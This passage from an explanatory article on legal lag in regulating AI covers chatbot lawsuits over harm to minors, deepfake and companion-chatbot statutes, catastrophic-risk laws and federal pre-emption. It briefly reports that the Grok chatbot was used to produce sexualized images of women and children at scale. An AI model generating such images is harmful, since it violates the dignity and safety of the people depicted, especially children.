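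The companies argued that the First Amendment protected a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, seven months after the suit began, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the app could count as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her complaints about ideas the characters expressed.

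This first ruling came quickly, but it only let the case continue. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's view of speech. Other families have filed similar suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August, and seven more suits against the company followed in November.

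State legislatures were about as fast as the court. New York's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on May 9, 2025, twelve days before Conway's ruling. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs that a user is suicidal and referring that user to help, and must remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. In October, California passed a law with similar duties and added protections for users the operator knows are minors. It also lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

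A court could have made Character Technologies pay Garcia, but it would have been unusual for a judge to order every chatbot company in the state to send a reminder every three hours. The lawsuits still helped the legislation. Garcia campaigned for the California bill, and the facts in her complaint gave legislators a concrete case to discuss. In November 2025, before the California law took effect and without a final judgment, Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

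The industry had more influence over how strict the laws were than over how soon they came. The day Governor Newsom signed the California law, he vetoed a tougher bill that would have kept from children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and Newsom said it might amount to a total ban on minors using such products.

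Europe acted earlier. In February 2023, a year before Setzer's death, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, another companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check. Like the FCC with cloned voices, it used a power it already had. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has also banned AI systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Commission proposed this ban in 2021, before companion chatbots were popular, but the ban could cover them because it describes an effect rather than a kind of software.

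Congress had passed no law on chatbots and minors by the end of 2025. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced that October, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age checks.

### Sexual images made by AI

In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Existing law gave adults who appeared in such images little recourse. Many states had banned sharing real nude photographs without consent, but it was unclear whether those bans covered fakes. Victims often couldn't find out who had made the image, and they usually couldn't sue the website because Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, protects sites from most liability for what their users post.

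Judges had little precedent to extend to fake nude images, but legislators could add a few words to an existing ban. Virginia did this in 2019, making it a crime to share falsely created nude images of a person in order to harass them. California gave victims a right to sue the same year.

The law against sexual images of real children was in place before AI could make them. In 1996 Congress banned sexual images edited to show an identifiable child, and in 2005 a federal appeals court upheld a conviction for a photograph in which someone had put a real boy's face on another body. Prosecutors could use the same ban for AI images. In May 2023 a jury convicted a North Carolina psychiatrist who had, among other crimes, used an AI tool to turn ordinary pictures of real children into sexual ones.

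The 1996 statute had also banned wholly invented images that appeared to show children. The Supreme Court struck that part down in 2002 because no real child was involved. Congress passed a narrower ban a year later, 14 years before the first face-swapped videos.

The federal response for adults came much later. In October 2023, students in New Jersey and Texas discovered that classmates had used AI to make nude images of them. One of the New Jersey girls sued a classmate in February 2024 under a 2022 federal law that Congress had written for real photographs. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that "undress" people in photographs, using California's general law on unfair business practices.

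Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and it became law in May 2025 after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Like the steamboat law, the Take It Down Act looks slow or fast depending on the starting date. It became law about seven and a half years after the Reddit videos, 19 months after the school cases and 11 months after the bill was introduced. Very few people wanted to defend these images, and large platforms such as Meta supported the bill. Civil liberties groups warned that a 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful pictures, but they couldn't stop a bill that nearly everyone else liked. Lobbying therefore had little to do with the long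 delay before June 2024. Congress began to treat the subject as urgent once the victims were schoolgirls whose families could testify.

In the EU, a 2024 directive requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, used it to produce sexualized images of women and children on a large scale. EU lawmakers were then negotiating the Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed the high-risk duties, and they added a ban on AI systems made to produce such images. The ban, which wasn't in the Commission's original proposal, has applied since December 2, 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. As with the drone rule that Congress put into a defense bill, lawmakers acted quickly because they could add the rule to a bill that was already in progress and had to pass.

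The US Senate also responded to Grok by passing the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026. The act would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes. The Senate had passed an earlier version in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

### Duties to prevent a catastrophe

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Courts have not yet ruled on this risk because nobody has standing to sue over a disaster that hasn't happened.

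Legislatures acted early on this problem. The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, nine months before that release. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable models to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission could begin fining companies a year later.

California needed two attempts to pass an AI safety law. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them. Much of the industry opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and also protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025,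 but the governor signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

These laws came quickly because they demand less than the first drafts did. A developer that was already writing a safety plan has to publish it and follow it. That costs much less than proving to a regulator that a model is safe, so the industry had less reason to fight. Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a person who thinks a company is ignoring its plan can complain but can't sue under the statute.

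Early rules are also hard to judge. Fourteen years of explosions showed that the 1838 steamboat act wasn't working, but a rule against rare disasters can be useless for years without anybody noticing. A published plan may help courts later, though. If a model contributed to a disaster and its developer had broken its own plan, the victims' lawyers would have strong evidence of carelessness.

### A fast statute that courts blocked

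In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called herself the "ultimate diversity hire." Elon Musk shared it. Governor Newsom said such videos should be illegal and promised to sign a bill soon, and on September 17, 53 days after the video appeared, he signed two.

One of them, AB 2839, took effect immediately and let people sue over materially deceptive election content distributed with malice. It allowed parody only with a label. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued on the day of the signing. On October 2, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839, which had been fully in force for 15 days.

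Mendez accepted that deepfakes could harm elections but thought the statute restricted far too much protected speech. He wrote that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel." The label had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, and in Kohls's case it would have filled the screen. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, AB 2839 under the First Amendment and AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230.

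California reached a first answer extremely quickly because it already had bills before the legislature when the video appeared, as the Senate did when the *Moselle* exploded. But that answer didn't last, and the legislature couldn't override the judge because he relied on the Constitution and a federal statute. It could only appeal or write a narrower law.

Speed probably wasn't the main reason for the failure, because political speech gets the strongest protection in American law and a slower bill with the same aim would have met the same objection. Laws against sexual deepfakes are easier to defend in court, since several state supreme courts had already upheld bans on sharing real intimate photographs. Not every challenge to an election law succeeded. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to block that state's law, partly because one of the challengers had waited more than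 a year to sue.

Courts also acted faster on the blocked statute than on any of the four problems in the table. They usually take years to make a new rule, but they can block one in days. Kohls didn't need evidence of what had gone wrong inside a machine. He asked for an emergency order when the law was already in force and an election was a few weeks away.

### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

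States have passed most American statutes on AI. Congress could override them through pre-emption, in which a valid federal statute displaces any state law that conflicts with it or that Congress expressly rules out.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that clause. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

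In June 2026, a bipartisan pair of House members proposed a compromise. Their draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would probably suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Chatbot and deepfake laws would be more likely to survive, since they regulate what a product does to its users. But companies could argue that requiring a chatbot to respond in a certain way regulates how it is developed, and courts would have to decide which laws the ban covers.

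Developers would get one rule across the country at once, which fifty legislatures and fifty state supreme courts can't provide. The danger is that Congress would take over from the states, which have been making the rules, and then fail to keep its own rule current. A three-year limit reduces this danger, because the states would regain their powers without another vote. The ten-year version would have kept the states out for longer than face-swapped videos have existed.

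Other bills would send more disputes to the courts. In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a plan for catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. With a statute like the House draft, courts across the country might no longer have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, the question Conway left open in Garcia's case.

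The new chief judge of the federal court for Northern California, where many AI companies are based, asked at a public discussion whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave courts "to figure out how we're going to do this," according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

### Measuring the lag from ability to rule

The dates for the four problems give the lags below, counted from the first event in the earlier table.

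| Problem | First ruling | First state statute | First federal statute | First EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted works | 26 months | None on infringement | None | Over 3 years before |
| Chatbots that harm minors | 15 months | 14 months | None by the end of 2025 | 11 months |
| Sexual images made by AI | 65 months | 19 months | 89 months | 77 months |
| Catastrophic risk | None | 4 months | None | 9 months before |

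A broader 2026 attempt to measure the lag between AI abilities and regulation covered six milestones, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. For each milestone, it recorded when the United States, Britain, the EU and China first officially recognized the new ability and when each first had a binding rule for it.

China was fastest on every milestone that had a rule, with a median of 10.2 months. The EU's median was between 32 and 62 months. The United States and Britain had no median because most of their milestones still had no binding rule when the count stopped at the end of 2025. Existing powers seemed to matter most. Italy used its data protection law to block ChatGPT about 120 days after its release, while the EU's special rules for such models took 51 months from the first proposal of the AI Act to the day they applied.

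These figures are fragile. Grouping the same data differently raises China's median from 10.2 months to 31. China is also recorded as responding to ChatGPT in 8.5 months and to GPT-4 in 5, but a single regulation of August 2023 covered both, and it looks faster for GPT-4 only because GPT-4 came out later. The timing of the 1976 cable television overrides had the same flaw. The estimate also leaves out court rulings, so it can't be used to compare courts with legislatures, and it ignores whether a rule worked or survived a challenge.

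Its most useful finding is that governments usually recognize a new ability quickly but take a long time to make a binding rule. American law on sexual deepfakes follows this pattern. Senator Ben Sasse introduced a federal bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018, a year after the Reddit videos, but Congress didn't pass the Take It Down Act until more than six years later.
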